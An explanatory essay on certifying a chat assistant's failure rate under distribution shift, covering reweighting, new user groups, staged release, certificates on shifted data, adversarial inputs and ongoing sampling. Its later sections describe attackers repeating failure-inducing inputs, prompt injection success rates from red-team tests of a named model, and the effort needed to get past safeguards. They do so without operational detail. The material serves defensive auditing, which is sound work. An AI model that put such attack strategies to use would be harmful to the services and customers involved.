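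A factor of 5 is generous for broad categories. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year. For the two categories, work and non-work, the largest likelihood ratio is 1.38, the chi-square divergence is 0.16 and the total variation distance is 0.20. Applying these to the October bound gives limits of 0.14, 1.4 and 20 per cent respectively.

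But narrower categories can change far more than broad ones. Questions about a product recall may go from a handful to thousands in a day, while the share of messages unrelated to work barely changes. Splitting categories further never reduces any of the three measures, so a figure computed from broad categories is a lower limit on the shift among the narrower ones.

The assumption that $r(k)$ stays the same is also less likely to hold for broad categories, because the balance between safe and risky questions can change inside a category. Narrow categories make the failure rates steadier but the ratios larger and harder to measure.

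### Choosing the allowance

An auditor can use past months to set a realistic allowance. Suppose the provider has classified all its traffic from May to October. For each of the five month-to-month changes, the auditor finds the growth factor of the category that grew most. If these factors are 1.4, 1.9, 1.3, 2.6 and 1.7, she might round up the largest and allow a factor of 3.

These figures make 3 a reasonable choice but do not prove that it is large enough, because November's change could be 20 even though the previous five were all below 3. If the six changes are exchangeable, November's has up to a one in six chance of exceeding 2.6. They may not be exchangeable, because the provider may know of a contract or a marketing campaign that has no precedent in the logs.

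If the auditor ignored categories with fewer than 1,000 conversations so that chance didn't distort her ratios, she would miss one that grew from 30 conversations to 300. All 1,994 failures that the October bound allows could be in categories this small. If she instead merges them into one category called "other", she can measure its total size but not the changes within it.

In *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, Lee and Wong (2026) study services that choose a model for each request. In their analysis, a longer window of past data reduces sampling error but keeps more records from before the last change, so more history is not always better. They recommend a wider margin for newly deployed models until enough test results have arrived. Their evidence comes from a simulation.

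The auditor could wait for the first inputs of November and compare them with October's. She would not need reviewers, since a classifier can sort inputs without judging the replies. But according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a small sample of the new traffic cannot by itself certify the total variation distance between the two months for arbitrary documents. Almost every long conversation is unique, so two samples may have no text in common even when they come from the same process. The auditor therefore has to sort conversations into groups first, and can then measure only how each group's share of the traffic changed.

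Cauchois and colleagues search the existing data for the subsets where a model does worst, then choose an allowance large enough to cover them. They reason that the future may resemble any part of the present, and describe the method as well motivated but still heuristic. As evidence that some shift is inevitable, they cite researchers who rebuilt two well-known image test sets by following the original procedures. Published models made 50 to 100 per cent more errors on the new versions, so an increase of that size is possible even when people try to keep everything the same.

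The auditor needs a rule for which subsets to include in the search. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time. If any subset of 20 per cent or less is allowed, the worst one consists entirely of errors, so the worst-case error rate is 100 per cent. In the October log, a subset of 0.1 per cent could consist entirely of failures. The auditor therefore has to search only subsets she can define without looking at the outcomes, such as the traffic in one language, on one topic or from one week.

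### Reweighting by known traits

If the auditor knows how the mix has changed, she does not have to assume the worst. She can give each sampled conversation the weight $w(k)$ of its kind and estimate the November rate as

$$\hat p_{\text{Nov}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(k_i)\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses this method to estimate a model's loss on a shifted population from the original sample.

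Suppose medical questions rise from 2 to 6 per cent of traffic and the rest shrink in proportion. To match the new mix, each medical conversation in the sample gets a weight of 3 and each of the others about 0.96. If the sample contains three failures, two of them medical, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.23 per cent.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is roughly $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence. In this example, the 3,000 readings count as about 2,770 equally weighted readings. At a divergence of 0.25, they would count as 2,400.

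The actual October sample contained no failures, so the reweighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights. If medical questions triple, the valid upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. Only 60 of the 3,000 conversations were medical, and the sample is consistent with a log in which every failure was medical, so tripling the medical questions could triple the failure rate. Treating the result as 2,770 conversations without failures would give a bound of 0.108 per cent, which is too low.

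Reading more medical conversations beforehand would have avoided this. If the October audit had been stratified, with 1,000 medical and 2,000 other conversations, all clean, the bound for the new mix would be about 0.14 per cent. This is slightly lower than the 0.15 per cent for the October mix because the auditor sampled the growing group at a higher rate. An auditor who expects a group to grow should sample it heavily before it does.

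Reweighting also needs accurate weights. In *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) calibrated prediction intervals for quality scores on white wines and applied them to red ones. The intervals were meant to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. Unadjusted intervals did so less often, as did intervals reweighted with estimated likelihood ratios. Worst-case intervals based on a Kullback–Leibler limit were far too wide. A compromise worked better. It assumes that the estimated ratios correctly rank inputs by how much their share grew, but does not rely on the size of the estimates. An auditor could use the same approach if she knew which topics were growing fastest but not by how much.

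Even perfect weights correct only for recorded traits. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, where teams had repeated the same experiments to test 25 hypotheses. They used each site's results to predict another's, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The resulting intervals contained the other site's result less often than they should have. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded traits explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites.

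Jin and colleagues did find some use for the visible shift, meaning the shift in recorded traits. On a standard scale, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the visible one, and intervals that allowed for an unexplained shift as large as the visible one were reliable without being very wide. An auditor might similarly allow more for unseen changes in months when the visible mix has moved a lot. Jin and colleagues limit this finding to natural variation between teams trying to do the same thing. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people, which is closer to what happens when a provider enters a new market.

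### When the responses change

All the bounds so far assume that the assistant's failure rate on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose November brings the same inputs as October, in the same proportions. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, the other two measures are zero, and all three bounds stay at 0.1 per cent. But if a new system prompt makes the assistant answer every question about drug interactions wrongly, and those questions make up 1 per cent of traffic, the real failure rate could be 1.1 per cent. A change that affected every reply could raise it to 100 per cent.

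Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared the two sorts of change in one experiment. They tested a system that sorts requests by what the user wants and declines to act when it is unsure. It was meant to be right in at least 90 per cent of the cases where it acted. When they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30 per cent, its accuracy in those cases fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting with the true proportions raised accuracy to 93.5 per cent, but the system acted on only 45.5 per cent of requests. With estimated proportions, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time and acted on 68.7 per cent of requests.

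They then left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help, because the change did not show in the inputs. At a severity of 5 per cent, newly labelled data restored the figure to 91.3 per cent, but the system acted on only about half of the requests. At 10 per cent, the method could no longer certify any threshold.

Statistics on a model's replies sometimes reveal a change that statistics on its inputs miss. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models that make decisions, changed how often each decision was the correct one. Detectors that monitored the inputs or the model's confidence missed the change, but a chi-square test on the proportions of the model's decisions detected it in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. Such a test can show an auditor that something has changed, but she still needs reviewers to find out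 whether failures have become more common.

An allowance can also cover changes in the assistant's responses. If an update turns at most 0.2 per cent of conversations from acceptable to failing, it adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. But the auditor cannot get that figure from the October labels. She would have to run the updated assistant on a random sample of October inputs and have reviewers read the new replies. If 3,000 new replies were all clean and the test reproduced the live service, she would again have a bound of 0.1 per cent for October's inputs. The limits on input shift would then apply to the updated system.

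### A group that was not in the log

In November the provider launches the assistant in Portugal. The October log contains no conversations in Portuguese, so there is a coverage gap. The likelihood ratio for the new group is infinite, because its October share was zero, and so is the chi-square divergence. Total variation remains finite, but it is simpler to treat the group separately. If it makes up a share $g$ of November's traffic,

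$$p_{\text{Nov}}=(1-g)\,p_{\text{old}}+g\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the Portuguese users account for 2 per cent of traffic and the rest is as it was in October. If the auditor knows nothing about the new group, she has to allow for all of its conversations failing. The bound is then 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 100, or about 2.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the new group. With a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, an unexamined group may make up at most 0.4 per cent of traffic.

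A small *pilot sample* changes this. The auditor draws 300 of the group's conversations at random, and reviewers find no failures. She now relies on two samples, so she divides the permitted 5 per cent error probability equally between them. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the October sample gives a bound of 0.123 per cent for the old traffic and the pilot gives 1.22 per cent for the new group. Together they give

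$$0.98\times 0.123\%+0.02\times 1.22\%\approx 0.145\%$$

with 95 per cent confidence. Reading 300 conversations has lowered the overall bound by a factor of more than 14.

By splitting the error probability, the auditor can state both bounds at once. If she needed only the overall rate, she could directly calculate the probability that both samples would be clean, and the bound would be about 0.098 per cent. The pilot adds nothing to this figure because she has now read more of the new group's traffic, relative to its size, than of the other group's.

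The same formula can include the limits on input shift. If old kinds of input may also become up to three times as common within the old traffic, the bound rises to 0.98 × 3 × 0.123 + 0.02 × 1.22, or about 0.39 per cent, which is still within the tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

But an overall rate of 0.145 per cent is compatible with a much higher rate in Portugal. Given the pilot results, the failure rate there could be as high as 1.22 per cent, or nearly 490 of the group's 40,000 conversations a month. A reader who saw only the overall figure would have to allow for 7.2 per cent, since all the failures could be in the new group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies errors in the commands that language models send to tools, states the general rule that a limit on the overall rate allows a rate up to $1/s$ times as high in a group with share $s$ of the traffic. The audit report should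 therefore give both the overall rate and the rate for Portugal.

Measuring the rate in a small group takes nearly as many readings as measuring it in a large one. To get a bound of 0.1 per cent for Portugal alone, reviewers would have to read nearly 3,000 Portuguese conversations, about as many as they read for the whole October log. Separate claims about many groups require even more reading. With 300 clean readings from each of fifty groups, the bound for each group would be 2.3 per cent instead of 1.0 if all fifty bounds are to hold together with 95 per cent confidence.

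Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples an auditor needs to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying that a system is right at least 90 per cent of the time. If the system is in fact right 95 per cent of the time, the auditor needs 179 examples for a single group, or 450 for each of fifty groups. If it is right only 91 per cent of the time, the auditor needs 13,407 for each of the fifty groups. Being close to the 90 per cent limit therefore adds far more to the number of examples needed per group than having many groups does.

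### Releasing in stages

The auditor can sample Portuguese conversations only after some Portuguese users have had access. A *staged release* gives a small number of them access first. Suppose the first stage is at most 0.4 per cent of traffic, or about 8,000 conversations a month. Even if all of these fail, the overall failure rate stays within 0.5 per cent, provided the rest of the traffic is no worse than in October. Reviewers read a random 300 of the 8,000, and the provider opens the service to the rest of the country only if the result is good enough. The overall promise holds throughout, but the first users bear any failures.

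The pilot represents later traffic only if its users resemble the later ones. If the provider picks them at random from everyone who has signed up, they should be much like the rest of the list. If it invites volunteers, it will probably get people who like trying new software, and they may write clearer requests than later users or push the assistant harder. Chatterji and colleagues' figures on first names suggest that most of ChatGPT's earliest users were men, and that this was no longer true two and a half years later. Even a random draw leaves out people who have not signed up yet, and it cannot show how users will behave once they are used to the product.

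The number of users matters too. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) treats users as draws from a population, each with their own mix of inputs, and derives a bound for a new population within a stated divergence of the old one. The error from limited data shrinks as the smaller of two numbers grows, the number of users tested or the number of examples from each. If the 300 pilot conversations came from ten enthusiasts, 30 from each, the smaller number would be ten. Reading more conversations from the same ten people would do little to tighten the bound, so the auditor would have to test more users.

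An allowance can cover some of the difference between early and later users. If no kind of Portuguese conversation becomes more than three times as common after the pilot, the group's bound triples to 3.7 per cent, but the overall bound rises only from 0.145 to 0.19 per cent. If a fifth of the later Portuguese conversations are of a kind that no early user tried, such as voice messages, the auditor has to allow for all of them failing. The overall bound then rises to 0.54 per cent, and the provider needs another pilot.

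### Tests of certificates on shifted data

Researchers have recently tested what happens to certificates when the data change. Most of these studies concern systems that may decline to answer, and the certificate sets an upper limit on the share of wrong answers among those given. This limit is usually between 5 and 20 per cent, far above the rates in the October audit.

Such certificates often fail when they make no allowance for shift. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that kept adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better on these abrupt changes, but it reduced violations from 60 to 4 per cent when the data changed gradually. Kotte attributes the failures to the models' ordinary error rate, which was above the limit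 on the new datasets. If a model is wrong 24 per cent of the time and the limit is 10 per cent, it has to decline at least 15.6 per cent of questions, however good the method.

A model can also stay fairly accurate while its certificate becomes useless. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested prediction sets that should have contained the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. In 12 combinations of model and new dataset, with 2,000 cases each, the sets never contained it. On one of the new datasets, two of the models still ranked the right answer first in 77 to 78 per cent of cases. Their confidence scores had changed, and the threshold for including an answer in a set depended on those scores.

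Certificates with a wide margin did better. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, stayed within its 15 per cent limit in 19 of 20 transfers to other data and reached 15.5 per cent in the other. Its rate on the original data was well below the limit, which left room for the rate to rise. Similarly, an October bound of 0.1 per cent leaves room for an increase under a tolerance of 0.5 per cent.

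A safety margin covers only a limited amount of drift, however. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a safety check for robot control with a 5 per cent limit on violations. The median violation rate stayed within the limit under four mild conditions, but rose to 5.4 per cent just outside the calibrated range and to 11.2 per cent further out. The paper recommends calibrating on a somewhat wider range than expected in use. *SHIFT-JEV* took a similar approach, certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data. Using the stricter of the two gave the fewest violations, although the paper cautions that this finding was made after the fact and needs confirmation.

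The same cases can produce different results if they arrive in a different order. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions and maths problems, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. For some arrangements, several standard methods exceeded their limits in all ten runs. A method that updated its evidence after each answer did not exceed its limit in any run. This method depends on knowing whether earlier answers were right, which an auditor of a chat service learns only from reviewers.

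Some of these violations do not contradict the original guarantee, which may hold only on average over many possible calibration samples. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that a particular threshold can have an error rate above the limit even without any shift, and that the total variation bound inherits this weakness. The October bound, by contrast, holds for this particular log with 95 per cent confidence, so the November bounds calculated from it hold with the same confidence if the allowance is correct.

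*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a method can issue certificates while avoiding false ones. Under a limit on the likelihood ratio, the method either certifies both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered, or refuses. Across 1,024 simulated settings, it issued a certificate in 583 when the likelihood ratios were known and in only 8 when they were estimated, without a violation in either case. A method that assumed the worst shift within the limit certified none. Plugging in estimates without allowing for their error led to statistically significant violations in 662 settings.

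Liu and colleagues also prove that if the auditor knows only the limit on the ratios, no method that has to estimate them can match one that is given them, however large the samples. In one family of simulations, the effective sample size for the traffic as a whole barely predicted how many labels the method needed (rank correlation 0.03). The same kind of measure, restricted to the questions the system would answer, had a correlation of 0.94. On a real transfer between two collections of reading questions, their method did not issue a certificate.

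## Inputs chosen to make the system fail

An auditor can get some idea from past months of how much ordinary drift to allow for. Customers who start asking about a product recall do not know which questions the assistant gets wrong, so their questions may raise or lower the failure rate. But an attacker looks for inputs that make the assistant fail and then sends those. The change in traffic between May and October therefore does not limit how far the attacker can raise the failure rate in November.

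### One input sent 10,000 times

Suppose two of the 2,000,000 October conversations failed. Each had a 0.15 per cent chance of being in the sample of 3,000, so the auditor has about a 99.7 per cent chance of missing both. If she does, she reports the usual upper bound of 0.1 per cent, far above the true rate of one in a million.

In November somebody discovers one of the two inputs, which makes the assistant fail every time, and sends it 10,000 times. If the month again has 2,000,000 conversations, the failure rate rises to 0.5 per cent, five times the October bound. The October certificate is still true, because it describes only October's list of conversations, two of which failed.

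That input became 10,000 times as common, while data from the earlier months had suggested allowing for a factor of 3. The total variation distance between the two months could be as small as 0.005. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would have covered the attack but made the bound much higher, and the logs can't guarantee that an attacker will stay within that limit.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes the general form of this attack. His attacker enters ordinary examples until the system makes a mistake, then repeats that mistake. If the ordinary error rate is $r$, the first mistake takes $1/r$ attempts on average, so the error rate over $m$ attempts is about

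$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}$$

An image classifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would make its first mistake after about 50 attempts. If an attacker has 10,000 attempts, the error rate is about 99.5 per cent.

We can use the October certificate to work out how long an attacker would need to find a failure by trying ordinary conversations at random. If at most 0.1 per cent of them fail, it would take at least 1,000 attempts on average. If only two in 2,000,000 fail, it would take a million. But attackers have better ways to search. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which an adversary reliably found errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million test cases. At that rate, a service the size of the October one would produce a failure about once in four years. The experiment shows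 that rare failures are not always hard to find, but it used an artificial dataset and an older kind of model, so we can't infer from it how hard the search would be on a chat assistant.

A chat assistant's replies also vary by chance, so an input that failed once may not fail again. Goodfellow argues that an attacker can still estimate how often each input fails and repeat the one that fails most often. If that input fails half the time, sending it 10,000 times produces about 5,000 failures.

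The provider could refuse repeated inputs. Goodfellow outlines this defence but calls it impractical, because attackers can vary the wording and many honest users send the same question. He expects that a successful defence will have to keep changing the system while it is in use, since anyone who finds a weak point in a fixed model can go on exploiting it.

### The rate, the chance of success and the harm

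The October bound applies to the failure rate in ordinary traffic. A bank that wants to give the assistant access to customers' accounts also needs to know how likely a determined attacker is to succeed at least once, and how much damage one success would do.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each input $i$ an *elicitation probability* $p_i$, the probability that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If someone sends $n$ inputs once each, the probability of at least one failure is

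$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 10,000 inputs each fail one time in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues distinguish this *aggregate risk* from the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest failure probability $p_i$ among the inputs, and from the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of inputs whose $p_i$ exceeds some threshold. A random sample from the logs mainly gives information about averages, but an attacker wants the input with the highest $p_i$, which can be close to 1 even if almost every other input is harmless.

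Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on its model Claude Opus 5 shows how much the share of attempts that succeed can differ from the share of scenarios with at least one success. The tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54 per cent in tasks where the model operated a computer screen. The two settings look equally safe by that measure, but the coding successes, about 45 in all, were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the roughly 15 successes on screen tasks all came from one scenario out of 14.

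Neither figure measures how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose the input that someone sent 10,000 times makes the assistant insult the sender. The failure rate is five times the certified bound, but only the person who asked for the insults sees them. If the input instead makes the assistant reveal the bank's customer records, the first success does most of the damage. An attacker who stopped there would have done that damage with a failure rate of one in two million.

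A failure rate is a good measure when the harm is roughly proportional to the number of failures, as with wrong opening hours or clumsy translations, but the wrong one when a single failure can do unacceptable harm.

The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. Goodfellow compares a guarded entrance that uses face recognition with a detector of faked images. Anyone who tries to get through the entrance in disguise risks arrest, so a low success rate per attempt may deter people. With the detector, an attacker can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and then publish the one that passes. Most chat services are more like the image detector. A bank could change that by tying every account to a checked identity and freezing it after three suspicious requests. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with one account would then succeed with a probability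 of about 0.3 per cent.

### Traffic that responds to the system

Researchers studied inputs that change in response to a system long before chat assistants existed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils based on the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

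In Hardt and colleagues' model, the first player publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. The second player knows the classifier and can change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection $-1$, so the second player will turn a rejection into an acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. The first player can anticipate this and design the classifier accordingly. Hardt and colleagues tried the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their cost estimates assumed, for example, that a spammer loses revenue by removing a link to malicious software. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong.

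This approach protects a system to the extent that something deters people from changing their inputs. Rewording a message to a chat assistant takes almost no effort, so an auditor who relied on this approach would have to point to some other deterrent, such as the risk of losing a verified account.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey a broader theory, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. They trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome. The theory writes $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying model $\theta$. Let $\phi$ be the assistant that ran in October and $\theta$ its replacement. The failure rate of the replacement in use is then

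$$R(\theta,D(\theta))=R(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[R(\theta,D(\theta))-R(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

where $R(\theta,D)$ is the failure rate of $\theta$ on traffic $D$. An auditor can estimate the first term by having the new assistant answer October's inputs, as OpenAI did in its simulations. The bracket contains the effect of people responding to the new assistant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data from the current system generally reveal nothing about how another would perform once people respond to it.

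Proofs in this theory usually assume a limit on how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The distance between $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of that change. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the loss function is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. An attacker can easily break the assumption. A small edit to the system prompt may open one weakness, and attackers may then send thousands of messages that exploit it.

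The basic theory also assumes that the same model always receives the same traffic, but attackers can keep learning about an unchanged model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) notes that most earlier work assumed people respond to a new model immediately, and studies what happens when they adapt gradually. If the assistant's October version was new that month, the log may contain no successful attacks because nobody had had time to find one.

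### Detectors whose opponents adapt

Malware detection provides years of evidence on this kind of response. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public detection tools and revise it until no tool flags it.

Detectors can get much worse when people choose inputs to make them fail. *MARD* (2026) tested several malware detectors on Android programs in the order the programs appeared. One detector, DroidEvolver, caught 78 per cent of malicious programs in 2018 and 8 per cent in 2021. Another, CL-Malware, updated itself with newly labelled examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious programs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed around 90 per cent from 2017 to 2019 and then fell to 71 per cent in 2021. An auditor who backtested it at the end of 2019 would have found nothing wrong. The system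 *MARD* proposes stayed above 84 per cent throughout, but its own developers made that comparison.

These results describe older detectors and data that end in 2021, and other collections show less decline. In *ADAPT* (2025), performance fell more on Android data than on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs. Even detectors that nobody updated kept high scores on BODMAS. Harmless programs also change over the years, so the declines come from both ordinary drift and deliberate evasion.

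*REPLICANT* (2026) measured accuracy under drift and resistance to attack separately over three simulated years of use. Unprotected detectors lost accuracy to drift, and attackers who could not see inside them evaded them 94 per cent of the time. Retraining on new samples improved accuracy over time. But retraining detectors already hardened against attack in the same way raised the share of attacks that succeeded from almost none to about a fifth. Only *REPLICANT*'s own method, which retrains on both new samples and attacks, did well on both measures. A provider that updates its assistant using ordinary traffic should therefore not assume that the updates also protect it from attackers.

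*EXE-Bench* (2026) scores detectors separately on performance at release, performance over time and resistance to an attacker with a stated limit on changes. An audit of a chat assistant could report the same three scores, but the October certificate would supply only the first.

### Attacks that are already in the log

The October failure rate includes attacks on the assistant, but only the ones people made that month, as often and as skilfully as they made them. If 200 of the 2,000,000 conversations were attempts to break the assistant, a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none of them.

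The auditor could look for the attempts and read all 200. If every one failed, she would know that no attacker succeeded in October. To estimate the success rate of future attempts, she would have to treat them as draws from the same process. The 95 per cent upper bound would then be 1.5 per cent per attempt, and at that rate someone who made 100 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A November attacker who has read about October's failed attempts is also unlikely to repeat them.

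Jones and colleagues extrapolate more efficiently. They estimate the elicitation probability of each input in a small test set, take the ten highest and convert each to $-\ln(-\ln p)$. On this scale, the highest values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so they extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

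Extrapolating from a small set of attempts to a larger one can reveal danger even when every attempt in the small set failed, which simple counting cannot do. But the method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it forecasts only what more attempts of the same kind would achieve. In the misuse tests, the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

### A cap on the attackers' share

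Another reply, that attackers are few, is only a forecast of their behavior unless some limit is enforced. A limit of 50 conversations a day per account would not be enough, because seven accounts could send the troublesome input more than 10,000 times in November.

Suppose instead that the provider checks the identity of most users and limits unchecked accounts to a combined 2,000 conversations a month, or 0.1 per cent of traffic. If attackers use only those accounts and the remaining traffic is like October's, the mixture formula used for a new user group gives an overall failure rate of at most about 0.2 per cent, even if every attack succeeds. This bound is usable, but an attacker with a stolen account could get around the limit.

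The cap does much less to prevent a first success. If each of the 2,000 attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent. The cap also doesn't limit the harm from that success. If one success could expose the customer records, the bank would need a separate restriction on what the assistant can access.

The share of inputs that come from attackers matters when someone chooses between two systems by their average error. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison from 2018 in which an image classifier hardened against attack made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one. The hardened classifier was the better choice only if attacks of the tested kind made up at least 7.1 per cent of inputs. That calculation counts every mistake equally, so it would not settle the bank's choice.

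### Proofs and attack exercises

A claim about attackers has to cover inputs that nobody has sent yet. The strongest evidence for such a claim is a proof that covers every input in a defined set. Suppose a pharmacy's tool lets the user choose among 20 medicines, 10 doses and 5 age groups, and always gives the same reply to the same choice. Reviewers can read all 1,000 replies. If they are all correct, the tool will reply correctly no matter which combinations people select or how often.

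Nobody can list every message that a person might type into a chat assistant, but the provider can still prove limits on what the assistant can do. For example, if the payment software sends money only after the customer confirms in a separate app, no wording can make the assistant send it without confirmation, provided the software works as designed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that controls how information flows through an AI agent, to rule out hidden instructions by design. Such a guarantee covers only the specified actions, so the assistant could still give bad advice about a payment.

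The auditor should check which inputs a proof covers. Some image classifiers come with a certified score, based on proofs that no small change to a given test image will alter the answer. Goodfellow points out that the score accounts for the worst small change to each image, but is still an average over randomly selected images. An attacker who can choose any image will choose one that the classifier already gets wrong.

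Where no proof is possible, an auditor can instead run an attack exercise, in which skilled testers try to make the system fail. The result means little unless the auditor reports how hard the testers tried. Gilmer and colleagues list what such a study should specify: the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, which inputs are allowed, and whether the attacker can respond to the defence and try again. For the October assistant, the auditor would also report the number of testers and their experience, the hours they spent, the attempts they made, and which safeguards were on.

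The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

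If testers make the system fail after six hours of trying, they have shown that a failure exists and that people with their skill and access can find it in that time. Finding nothing in six hours doesn't show that the system has no failures, because the testers might find one in the seventh hour, or someone with a different idea might.

Results can also depend on whether the attacks were developed before the model was available to test them on. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist those and still fail against new ones. The automated attacker in its coding tests of Opus 5 had trained on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. However, the attacker knew the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which Anthropic considers more than most real attackers would have.

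Some developers publish less than this. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported success rates for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no test of this kind for its Gemini 3 models. The bank can't tell from a single score how much a persistent attacker gains by trying again. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers complete prevention impossible in general but sees real progress in specific cases. That makes it even more important to say which cases the testers tried.

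The formula from the October audit does not apply to an exercise with chosen inputs, even when the exercise finds no failures. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The attacker had ten attempts at each, and none succeeded. For 129 random draws with no failures, the formula would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 2.3 per cent. But Anthropic selected these scenarios, and they are not a random sample of what attackers will try next. The result is good evidence that the safeguards withstood those attacks, but it gives no bound on the share of future attacks that will succeed.

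## Renewing the claim and deciding when it lapses

The auditor can learn how often the assistant fails in November by sampling that month's conversations as they arrive. She then doesn't have to argue that November resembles October, but she has to wait until the month ends for the result.

### A new sample every month

A program selects each arriving conversation with a fixed probability of 0.15 per cent, regardless of its content. In a month of 2,000,000 conversations, it selects about 3,000, usually within 110 of that number. All possible samples of a given size are equally likely, so the hypergeometric calculation used for October still applies. If reviewers read exactly 3,000 conversations and find no failures, the auditor can certify with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1,994 of November's conversations failed.

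The provider must not know which conversations the program will select, or it could send those to a better model. The auditor can combine each conversation's identifier with a key that only she holds, compute a hash, and select the conversation if the hash falls in the lowest 0.15 per cent of possible values. If she publishes a hash of the key beforehand and reveals the key after the month ends, anyone can check the selection.

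New kinds of traffic enter the sample automatically. If Portuguese users make up 2 per cent of November's conversations, the sample will include about 60 of their conversations. If somebody sends one failing input 10,000 times, it will include about 15 copies. If the provider's privacy terms allow it, the auditor can also copy a selected conversation on arrival, before the user deletes it or a retention period ends.

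Lee and Wong also give every request a minimum chance of being audited, which was 28 per cent in their simulation. At that rate, the October assistant would need 560,000 audits a month.

Each monthly certificate has a 5 per cent risk of being wrong. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong can be as high as 46 per cent. If the auditor wants 95 per cent confidence that all twelve are correct, the bound for a clean month rises from 0.10 to 0.18 per cent.

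Monthly sampling cannot bound the failure rate for a whole month until the month ends. On 10 November, after about 900 clean readings, the auditor can certify a failure rate of at most 0.33 per cent for the first nine days, but she has no bound for 20 November. Anyone who uses the assistant that day is assuming that it still works as it did before. Regular sampling limits how long that assumption can stay wrong without anyone noticing.

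### How long a rise goes unnoticed

Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever a month's 3,000 readings contain five or more failures. If a share $p$ of the month's conversations failed, the expected number in the sample is $\lambda=3000p$, and the probability of an alarm is very nearly

$$1-\sum_{x=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}$$

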